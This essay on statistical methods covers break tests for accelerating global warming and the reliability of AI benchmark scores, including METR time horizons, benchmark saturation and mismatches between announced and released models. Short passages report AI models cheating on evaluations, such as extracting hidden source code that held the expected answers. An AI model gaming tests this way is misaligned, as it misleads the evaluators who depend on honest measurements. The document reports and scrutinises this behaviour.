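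Outside evidence makes a change more plausible. Lenssen compared climate model simulations for 2000–2012 and 2013–2025 and found that the average warming rate rose from 0.18°C to 0.30°C a decade, although the individual simulations varied so much that the two ranges overlapped. Cleaner air is the leading explanation, because some pollution reflects sunlight and had been offsetting part of the warming. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that satellite and ocean measurements, which fluctuate less than surface temperatures, already showed the Earth gaining heat faster. But Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Live Science in 2026 that he was still unsure whether warming had accelerated.

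### When errors are correlated

Ordinary break tests treat the noise in each reading as independent of the noise in the others. But in temperature data, a warm month usually follows another warm month, and a run of them can look like a new trend.

To demonstrate the problem, Beaulieu and colleagues fitted HadCRUT with a model that wrongly assumed independent errors. It produced a change in the 1970s, another in 2000 and an acceleration in 2012. But the leftover errors were strongly correlated, and the later breaks disappeared once the researchers allowed for that correlation.

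Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, measured how often a common test for acceleration gives a false alarm when the true trend is straight. The test included a standard correction for correlated errors, and its false-alarm rate should have been 5%. The rate was 7.5% when monthly errors were independent and 31% when each month's error carried over 95% of the previous one. For errors like those in the real temperature data, it was 12–14%. Vera-Valdés had to raise the critical value from 1.96 to about 2.5–2.6 to bring the rate down to 5%.

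### A sudden break or a smooth curve?

Foster and Rahmstorf ran two tests that both rejected a constant warming rate. In one, the rate jumps around 2013, while in the other it climbs steadily from 1970. Vera-Valdés proved that if the true trend curves upward smoothly, a break test will eventually reject a straight line and return a break date, even though no abrupt change happened then.

The reason lies in the F statistic. If ρ is the share of the squared error that a second line removes, the formula becomes

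**F = (n − 4)/2 × ρ/(1 − ρ)**

When the true trend is straight, ρ shrinks as readings accumulate, and F stays within its usual range. But two lines always fit a curved trend better than one, so ρ levels off above zero and F keeps growing. If a second line removes 10% of the squared error, F is 2.6 with 50 readings and 28 with 500.

A noiseless quadratic curve bends steadily and has no real break. Fitting a separate straight line to each half, instead of one line to the whole curve, reduces the squared error to one sixteenth, and no other split does as well. The best break date is therefore the midpoint of whatever data the analyst has, which would be 1995 for data from 1970 to 2020 and 2000 for data from 1970 to 2030. A real break should stay roughly where it is as data arrive, so re-estimating the date is a useful check.

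If temperatures since 1970 had followed a quadratic, with steady acceleration, the test would put the break near 1997 instead of 2013. The later date suggests that most of the acceleration was recent, but a curve that steepens towards the end could also produce that date. When Vera-Valdés estimated the curve's shape from the data, it was steeper than a quadratic in all five datasets, though the estimates were imprecise.

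The choice between a break model and a quadratic affects forecasts more than it affects the test. Foster and Rahmstorf's break model puts current warming at 0.34–0.42°C a decade, while their quadratic gives 0.25–0.29°C. They considered the quadratic good for detecting acceleration but poor for estimating the present rate, because separate ten-year trends agreed better with the break model.

Even when a sudden break has occurred, its date can be uncertain. Hansen found strong evidence that American economic growth became less variable in 1983. One method gave a 90% confidence interval for the date of only three calendar quarters, but another, designed to be reliable for smaller breaks, gave an interval from late 1980 to late 1993.

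### When did the acceleration become detectable?

Since a break date can mislead, Vera-Valdés tested directly for curvature:

temperature = α + λt + βt ln t + effects of El Niño and the sun + noise

The warming rate is constant if β is zero and rising if β is positive. The term t ln t curves upward less and less over time, so it doesn't require a sudden change or a steady acceleration. The model estimates the trend together with the effects of El Niño and the sun, so the test includes uncertainty about the size of those effects. This partly answers Lenssen's objection, but the model could still describe El Niño badly.

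Vera-Valdés applied it to five datasets of monthly temperatures. The first window of data ran from January 1970 to January 1990, and each later window added one month, up to December 2025. Testing each of the 432 windows at the 5% level would give many chances for a false alarm. Vera-Valdés therefore simulated series with a constant warming rate, found the largest t statistic across all the windows in each series, and used those maximums to set the critical value. This corrects for testing at many dates, just as the largest-F test corrects for searching over many possible break dates.

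| Dataset | t statistic, all data | First detection, uncorrected | First detection, corrected for 432 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 4.24 | May 2017 | July 2023 |
| GISTEMP (NASA) | 4.22 | March 2016 | September 2023 |
| ERA5 | 4.34 | December 2017 | July 2024 |
| HadCRUT | 3.17 | December 2019 | not by end of 2025 |
| Berkeley Earth | 2.85 | July 2023 | not by end of 2025 |

In a single test on all the data, every dataset's test statistic exceeds the corrected critical value of about 2.5–2.6. Only three datasets remain significant after the further correction for repeated testing. Someone who decided in advance to test once, at the end of 2025, could use the single-test result, but someone who had checked every month and wanted to announce the first significant result would need the further correction.

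These dates show when a change became detectable, which can be well after it began. If warming did speed up in 2013 or 2014, as Foster and Rahmstorf estimate, the change took about a decade to become detectable under the stricter standard. Beaulieu and colleagues used data to 2023, when the evidence was just emerging. They also did not adjust for El Niño. Without the El Niño and solar adjustments, Vera-Valdés found no significant result in any window of any dataset after correcting for repeated testing.

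The result also depends on the starting year. With data starting in 1960, all five datasets show acceleration even after the correction, but with data starting in 1975, only NOAA does. The longer record includes part of the mid-century period of little warming, so the test may be detecting the well-known change around 1970.

Global averages may also hide changes that began earlier in some places. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés, 2026) estimated trends for separate areas of a world map. It found at least a 90% probability of acceleration in 13.6% of areas using data for 1970–1990, and in 39.7% using data to 2026. The earliest clear signals were in some high-latitude regions, and averaging these with places where little had changed could delay detection.

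*Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (Aghaei A., Phillips and Kantz, 2025) compared one slope with two joined slopes at every land point on a global grid. It found that warming had sped up in some areas and slowed in others, and that many places shifted to much faster warming around 1980. Maps of such results require care, because a test at the 5% level would flag about one point in twenty even if no trend had changed anywhere.

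### Testing dates when nothing happened

If a break test gives a strong result at the date of a famous event, the analyst can run the same test at placebo dates, when no such event occurred. If those results are equally strong, the result at the event's date is not unusual. This method needs no formula for the noise, because the placebo results show how large the test statistic often gets in that series.

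In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) used this check on four AI milestones of 2022, including the launch of ChatGPT in November. They combined monthly counts of American AI patent publications with an index of Google searches for 20 AI-related terms. For each month of 2022, they took the 12 months on either side and compared one model of the whole period with separate models of each half. A higher score meant that splitting improved the fit more. The eight months without a chosen milestone served as placebos.

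February, a placebo month, had the highest score. The month of ChatGPT's release ranked 11th of 12. April, when the image generator DALL-E 2 was released, ranked second, but the milestone months averaged −2.09 and the placebo months −2.26, almost the same. The score was negative in ten of the 12 months, which means that splitting the data usually made the fit worse. This is not surprising with only 12 months in each half.

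Rafe and Das call the analysis exploratory, and it provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT changed AI development or public interest. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so most of the patents published in the following year had already been filed when ChatGPT appeared. The patent counts also caused most of November's low score, and the month ranked fifth on the search data alone.

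The design could not have produced a result significant at the 5% level anyway. If all 12 months were equally likely to rank first, an event month would do so by luck one time in 12, or 8%. Reaching 5% takes at least 20 candidate dates. The windows also overlapped heavily. For example, the 24 months around October and the 24 around November share 23 months, so a real break in November would also have raised the scores of neighbouring placebo months. Placebo dates work better when they are numerous and far enough from the event that their windows exclude it.

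## How much can one AI benchmark score be trusted?

A structural break test needs several readings after a possible change, but a new AI model often has only one headline score when it is released. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. The questions are a sample of those the testers could have asked, so the score contains sampling error even if nothing else goes wrong. The score also depends on how the testers ran the model and on who decided to publish the result.

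### Two models three points apart

If a model has a true success rate p on questions of a certain kind, and a benchmark contains n independent questions of that kind, the standard error of its score is

**√(p(1 − p)/n)**

Suppose model A gets 83% of 500 questions right and model B gets 80%. Their standard errors are 1.7 and 1.8 points. Because the variances add, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 7.8, so model B could still be the better one. With the same scores, the interval would exclude zero only if the benchmark had at least about 1,300 questions. Even at that size, a true gap of three points would produce an interval that excludes zero only about half the time.

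This calculation treats the models as though they had answered different questions. If both answered the same 500, a hard question lowers both scores, and only the questions on which they disagree show which is better. If A alone solved b questions and B alone solved c, the standard error of the gap is

**√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n**

With b at 30 and c at 15, the gap is still three points, but the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 5.6. With b at 60 and c at 45, the interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if a developer publishes only the two totals.

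### Noise that the formula misses

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, usually runs each task six to eight times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

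If the mixed tasks are coin flips, two thirds of the variance in a single run comes from which tasks are on the test, and more runs don't reduce that part. On a hypothetical test of 30 such tasks, the standard error would be 9.1 points with one run per task and 7.8 with six, and further runs could lower it only to about 7.5. Extra runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same 30 tasks, because the choice of tasks then matters less.

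The same pattern holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all passes or all failures. The standard model, which treats runs as independent, predicts about 60%.

A score also carries less information when the benchmark's questions are related. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others. If each family has m tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With the suite's average of 2.9 tasks per family and a correlation of 0.5, the 228 tasks carry as much information as about 117 independent ones. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's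 size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task instead of 16 times.

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't reduce the rate of grading errors. If a grader marks 5% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right, a model with a true success rate of 80% will score 76.4%, and the measured gap between any two models will be 7% smaller than the true gap. Worse, the errors can affect some models more than others. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers detected and scored cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

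Leaked questions raise a score directly. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60%, but a tenth of the questions were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 64%, and that four-point gain is bigger than the gap between models A and B.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A later model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 98%, and a model that scored 99% would probably have matched some of the errors.

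### The conditions of the test

A model's score also depends on test conditions unrelated to the model's quality, as a wind farm's output depends on the wind. Testers can give the model more computing power to reason with, a tool for running code, a more helpful prompt or several attempts.

The number of attempts allowed per question can greatly affect the score. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each question on each attempt, and the tester counts a question as solved when any of four attempts succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. But if the model always solves a quarter of the questions and never solves the rest, four attempts still give 25%. The single-attempt score alone therefore isn't enough to work out how much extra attempts would raise the score.

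| Condition | How it can raise a score | What a like-for-like comparison holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | More reasoning and checking | Limit on tokens (the units of text a model processes) or cost per question |
| Tools and scaffold (the software that lets a model act) | Running code, searching, recovering from errors | The same tools, or equal effort to find the best ones |
| Prompt | Hints about method or format | The same wording and examples |
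| Attempts | Choosing the best or most common answer | Their number, and the rule for choosing |
| Questions | An easier or leaked subset | The same version of the full set |
| Grading | Accepting partial or improper solutions | The same grader and rules on cheating |

The comparison must also use the same version of the model that readers are interested in, which is often the one on sale.

The analogy with weather is limited because, unlike a storm, more computing can be bought. A score from an expensive run therefore shows a real ability, though at a high price. If computing gets cheaper, many more people will be able to afford that ability. A graph of score against cost is more informative than either a cheap or an expensive result alone.

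Using the same scaffold for every model isn't always fair, since a scaffold may suit some models better than others. METR chooses a scaffold for each model on a small set of development tasks, then runs the main test on a separate, larger set. If METR instead chose the scaffold that did best on the main test, the score would partly reflect luck.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. METR instead measures how long a human expert takes to do each task, and estimates the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

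The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays professionals to try the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then fits a curve for each model:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the length of the task and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model's chance of success is one half. The slope β determines how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

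Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. Those figures imply a β of about 0.59. With that β, the curve predicts success on 81% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour tasks.

Because the curve slopes so gently, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. If the true success rate on 12-hour tasks were 60% instead of 50%, a curve with the same slope would fall to 50% at nearly 24 hours. The results of a few tasks can shift the measured success rate by ten percentage points.

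### Taking the Opus 4.6 reading apart

On 20 February 2026, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. Eleven days later, it corrected a modelling mistake and the figure fell to 11 hours 59 minutes, although the model and its results on the tasks had not changed.

In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry explained that the fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Opus 4.6 passed more than half of the tasks at most task lengths in the suite, so flattening its curve moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

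*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the corrected figure. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, says recent readings are so noisy because the suite has few very long tasks and their lengths are more often guessed than measured. The upper limit is more than twice as long as any task in the suite, so it comes from extending the curve past the data.

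METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within each family and runs within each task, allowing repeats. It fits a new curve to each sample, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval reflects how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite, but not errors in the lengths of those tasks or uncertainty about the curve's shape.

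Barry's note includes several other reasonable analyses. The table shows how much they changed the reading. The figure for a shared slope is calculated from the note's noise-adjusted result.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First published | about 14.5 hours |
| After the modelling fix | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
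| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Even the lowest figure is just inside the confidence interval. The shared-slope analysis deserves particular attention because it predicted results on task families left out of the fit better than the other alternatives did.

Failures on very easy tasks had a surprisingly large effect on the estimate. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The original curve had to be flatter to allow for failures on easy tasks, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and the 50% horizon fell, even though performance had improved.

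The drop on private tasks may not be evidence of leaked questions, even though other models' horizons usually changed by no more than 5–10% without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Opus 4.6's advantage on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research problems. It passed every run of one problem that its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had always failed.

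Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. These tasks all involve making a program or model perform better, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. The 12-hour result therefore most likely reflects a real strength, magnified by a handful of tasks. Leaving out the public tasks also leaves out much of the work at which the model was strongest, so the seven-hour result isn't simply a corrected version of the 12-hour one.

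The level is more uncertain than which model was better. Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours, close to the lower limit for Opus 4.6. But both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusual mix of tasks or an error in a task's estimated length would have affected both. As with models A and B, comparing them task by task would be a stronger test than checking whether their intervals overlap.

### Why noisy task lengths raise the highest readings

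Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. When METR has no usable time from a human attempt, a researcher or another expert estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of the tasks relied on an expert's estimate.

This noise causes regression to the mean among the tasks. A task can have one of the longest labels in the suite because it is long or because someone overestimated it, so the tasks labeled longest are on average shorter than their labels.

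Suppose the true task lengths in a suite have a median of 20 minutes and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in natural logs. Suppose also that an expert's estimate adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.05 on the same scale. Because of regression to the mean, the best estimate of a task's true length is closer to the median than its label is, keeping 2.5² / (2.5² + 1.05²), or 85%, of the logarithmic distance. For a task labelled 16 hours, the best estimate is about nine hours. If METR had timed four successful people instead, it would be 14.6 hours.

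A model that passes half of the tasks labelled 16 hours may therefore be passing half of a group that typically takes nine hours, which would make its 50% horizon too high. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because some tasks labelled one hour really take four. When a model fails those, its success rate on short tasks looks worse than it is.

Because nobody can remove the noise from the task-length labels, Barry made many copies of the data with extra noise, measured how far the horizon rose, and extended the pattern backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave the 7 hours 38 minutes in the table, a reduction of 36%. The result is very uncertain, because adding as much noise as the data probably already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

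A cruder check supports a smaller correction. Lowering every label above eight hours to eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by only 10–15%.

Another error may make the estimate too low. METR averages only the successful human attempts, although people who failed might have needed much longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. It's therefore unclear whether the 12-hour estimate was too high overall, even though noisy labels alone probably raised it.

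### Readings beyond the end of the suite

The suite was running out of hard tasks even before the Opus 4.6 result. Time Horizon 1.1 had increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which METR (2026) said made the intervals for recent models much tighter. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. A higher measurement could show that a model was very capable, but not whether its time horizon was 20 hours or 60. The following month, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. It had to rely partly on other information, including some from Anthropic, to judge that the model was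 roughly on trend.

In their October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian examined a different weakness, the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI models, then used a flexible curve to relate that difficulty to human time.

Difficulty for AI barely rose as task length increased from about two to 30 minutes, so moving from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some models with horizons of 2–15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

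For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided, so the re-analysis gives no reason to reject the 12-hour figure. However, it does not check the human times, because Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR had measured them well. They also warn that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change beyond 30 hours. If much longer tasks were little harder for AI, a modest improvement could produce an enormous jump in the score.

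The new suite METR introduced on 20 November 2026 adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at work that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The accompanying post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

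Longer tasks make higher readings possible, but a model's horizon on the new suite can be compared with an older model's only if both have done the same tasks. When METR moved to version 1.1, horizons changed mainly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs. The two earlier suites can't confirm each other either. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that they share 1,707 runs and 155 tasks, more than two thirds of the tasks in the newer of the two.

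### When the announced model is not the released one

A benchmark score can depend heavily on which version of a model is tested. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where no earlier model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that created FrontierMath, tested the released version and got about 10%.

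Sampling error cannot explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch AI's. OpenAI probably used an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a set of 290, so the standard errors of their scores were about 3.2 and 1.8 points. The gap is about four times its standard error. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better scaffold or an easier mix of problems.

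The model had also changed. In the ARC Prize Foundation's tests on its benchmark of visual puzzles, the December version scored 76%, and 88% with about 172 times as much computing. The released version scored 53% at its medium setting. The December results overstated what customers could buy in April, but not where scores were heading, since GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6%.

The second case involved LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later.

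The experimental version had been tuned to produce answers that people liked. More votes would only have confirmed its rating, just as more races in 2009 would have confirmed the speed of the swimsuits. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that readers could judge the answers themselves, and promised to change its rules.

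Shivalika Singh and colleagues later reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the launch. If all 27 had been equally good, noise alone would on average have put the highest-rated one about two standard deviations above its true level. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis, and the variants could have differed in quality.

Test operators now do more of the measurement themselves. Epoch AI runs benchmarks on released models and identifies the question set it used. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public and METR is confident in its estimate. Software and staff look for runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs before the score is final.

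Outside testing doesn't remove every selection effect. METR lacks the capacity to measure every model, and in August 2026 it still hadn't published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers can also influence what gets published. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol tests before its release.

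## Has AI progress sped up, or did a few models run ahead?

AI progress has sped up since 2024 on most measures that go back far enough to show a change. The faster pace began around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The evidence for a second speed-up since late 2025 depends more on which measure and which models an analyst uses. Some models have run well ahead of the trend, but later models kept up the faster pace, so a few lucky results would not explain it.

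### The change in 2024

Most benchmarks become saturated within a few years, so a long trend has to join several of them together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumed that

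**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' results link the benchmarks. It doesn't use dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Among models that set a record on release, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 96% increase fell just short of their threshold for detecting an acceleration. They also estimated how capability translates into METR's time horizons, and by that conversion the time horizons' doubling time would have fallen from 6.4 months to 3.3.

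One early model that ran ahead of the trend can make a later speed-up look larger. GPT-4 scored 1.60 on this scale in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.21 higher 15 months later. GPT-5 then added another 0.84 in under 14 months. Based on these three models alone, progress became about 4.5 times as fast, but the fitted lines show a doubling. If GPT-4 had scored a little lower, progress over the next 15 months would have looked less slow.

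Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the same change by checking how well different curves predict later results. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves on each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

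They fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on the later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. Extra parameters usually improve such predictions only if they capture a real pattern.

On three of the four measures, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line worked best.

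This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence of how. Several curves that steepen smoothly predicted nearly as well as the two lines, much as a bend and a quadratic both fitted the temperature record. There is also only one acceleration to test against, and successive rounds share most of their data, so a curve that handles the events of 2024 well is credited for it repeatedly. Epoch AI describes its ranking of the curves as approximate and not as a formal test.

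The split also doesn't show that reasoning caused the change. Around the same time, developers began using more computing power to answer each question and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on those conditions. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real speed-up.

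### A second speed-up since late 2025?

A more recent study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), found an even sharper change, though only on one of its two measures. It used eight AI research tasks to test how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every model, codes and runs them. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip common in AI research. At least two human experts tried each task under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

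The main measure is the compute multiplier, the computing time the expert needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If an expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the multiplier is 2. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Even at the slow end of that interval, the multiplier would grow 5.3-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold before.

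Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the break by running Chow tests at a series of dates, and the strongest result fell at the release of GPT-5.2. Picking the date this way tends to exaggerate the difference between the two periods, but probably not enough to make a steady trend look like a change this large. The measurements are also noisier than one would guess from the doubling times. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

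Final scores are evidence against a general acceleration. They measure how good a model's best solution was, regardless of how quickly the model reached it. The typical leading model's score relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The two results can both be right, because research has diminishing returns. Suppose an expert reaches 50% of the final score after 5 hours, 60% after 6 hours, 95% after 20 hours and 100% after 40. A weak model that needs 40 hours to reach 50% has a multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. If it improves to 60% in the same 40 hours, its multiplier rises by a fifth, to 0.15. But a strong model that improves from 95% to 100% in the same 40 hours doubles its multiplier, from 0.5 to 1. Steady gains in quality can therefore look like a sudden gain in efficiency as models approach the expert's level. Jaffe and Sherburn used GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0 as extra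 reference points for models far from that level, which may reduce this effect but not remove it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the most direct evidence, an investigation in which METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, they estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

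At that rate, the year to October 2026 brought nearly 23 months of progress at the earlier pace. The comparison period also begins almost exactly where Ho and colleagues placed their break, so this speed-up would come on top of the one in 2024. (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the comparison period as only the previous 12 months, but had no part in the investigation.)

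The uncertainty is greater than the confidence interval shows. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judged the rate to be about twice the historical one, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

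Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

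METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI assistance to Anthropic's own researchers accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, sustaining the faster pace depends on that assistance continuing to grow. Cotra argues that because computing power still grows at its old rate, researchers must find improvements two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If experiments and labour contribute equally to those discoveries, this takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easiest ideas first, the amount of help needed to hold the new pace keeps rising.

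Time horizons have not shown a second speed-up. METR's original report found a doubling every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's estimates for recent models implied a doubling every 3.6 months on its old suite of tasks and every 2.9 months on its new one. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. If capabilities across the industry had grown twice as fast in the past year, the doubling time should have roughly halved. But a trend fitted to several years of models would understate such a recent change, and the suite used for most of 2026 could no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

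The table shows how much the size of the acceleration varies with the measure.

| Measure | Growth rate relative to earlier | Change begins |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, combined scale | 1.96 times | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, ECI, time horizons and mathematics | 2 to 3 times, for reasoning models | 2024 |
| Epoch AI, WeirdML V2 | no change found | – |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, compute multiplier | 4.7 times | December 2025 |
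| Jaffe and Sherburn, final score | no change found | – |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times | October 2025 |
| METR, all developers | 1.4 times | October 2025 |

### What else could bend the line

A faster release schedule can look like faster progress. If a new record-setting model arrives every eight months, the best available model is four months old on average, compared with one month old if a new one arrives every two months. A daily series tracking the best available model would gain three months of progress from this change alone. If the change happened within a year, growth would appear to rise by a quarter that year. The effect would end once the schedule stopped changing.

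Epoch AI checked whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster. It drew straight lines between successive records so that more frequent releases would not steepen the series. It also repeated the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The conclusions held in both cases, so release schedules do not explain the change in 2024.

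A related problem is that a lucky score is more likely than an unlucky one to enter a series made only of record-setters. Epoch AI's table of ECI records includes a December 2024 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with a score of 135.2. That score was less than one point above the previous record and had an uncertainty range of 124.3 to 136.9, so the model may not have been the best of its time.

Luck in record scores raises the level of a trend more than its slope, unless the number of competing models changes. Suppose scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the number of equally good models competing for each record rises from two to ten. The winner's expected luck then rises by about 2 points. On the public ECI scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150, the frontier gained about 1.5 points a month between those two models. At that rate, the extra luck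 equals less than six weeks of progress, spread over the time it took for the number of models to grow.

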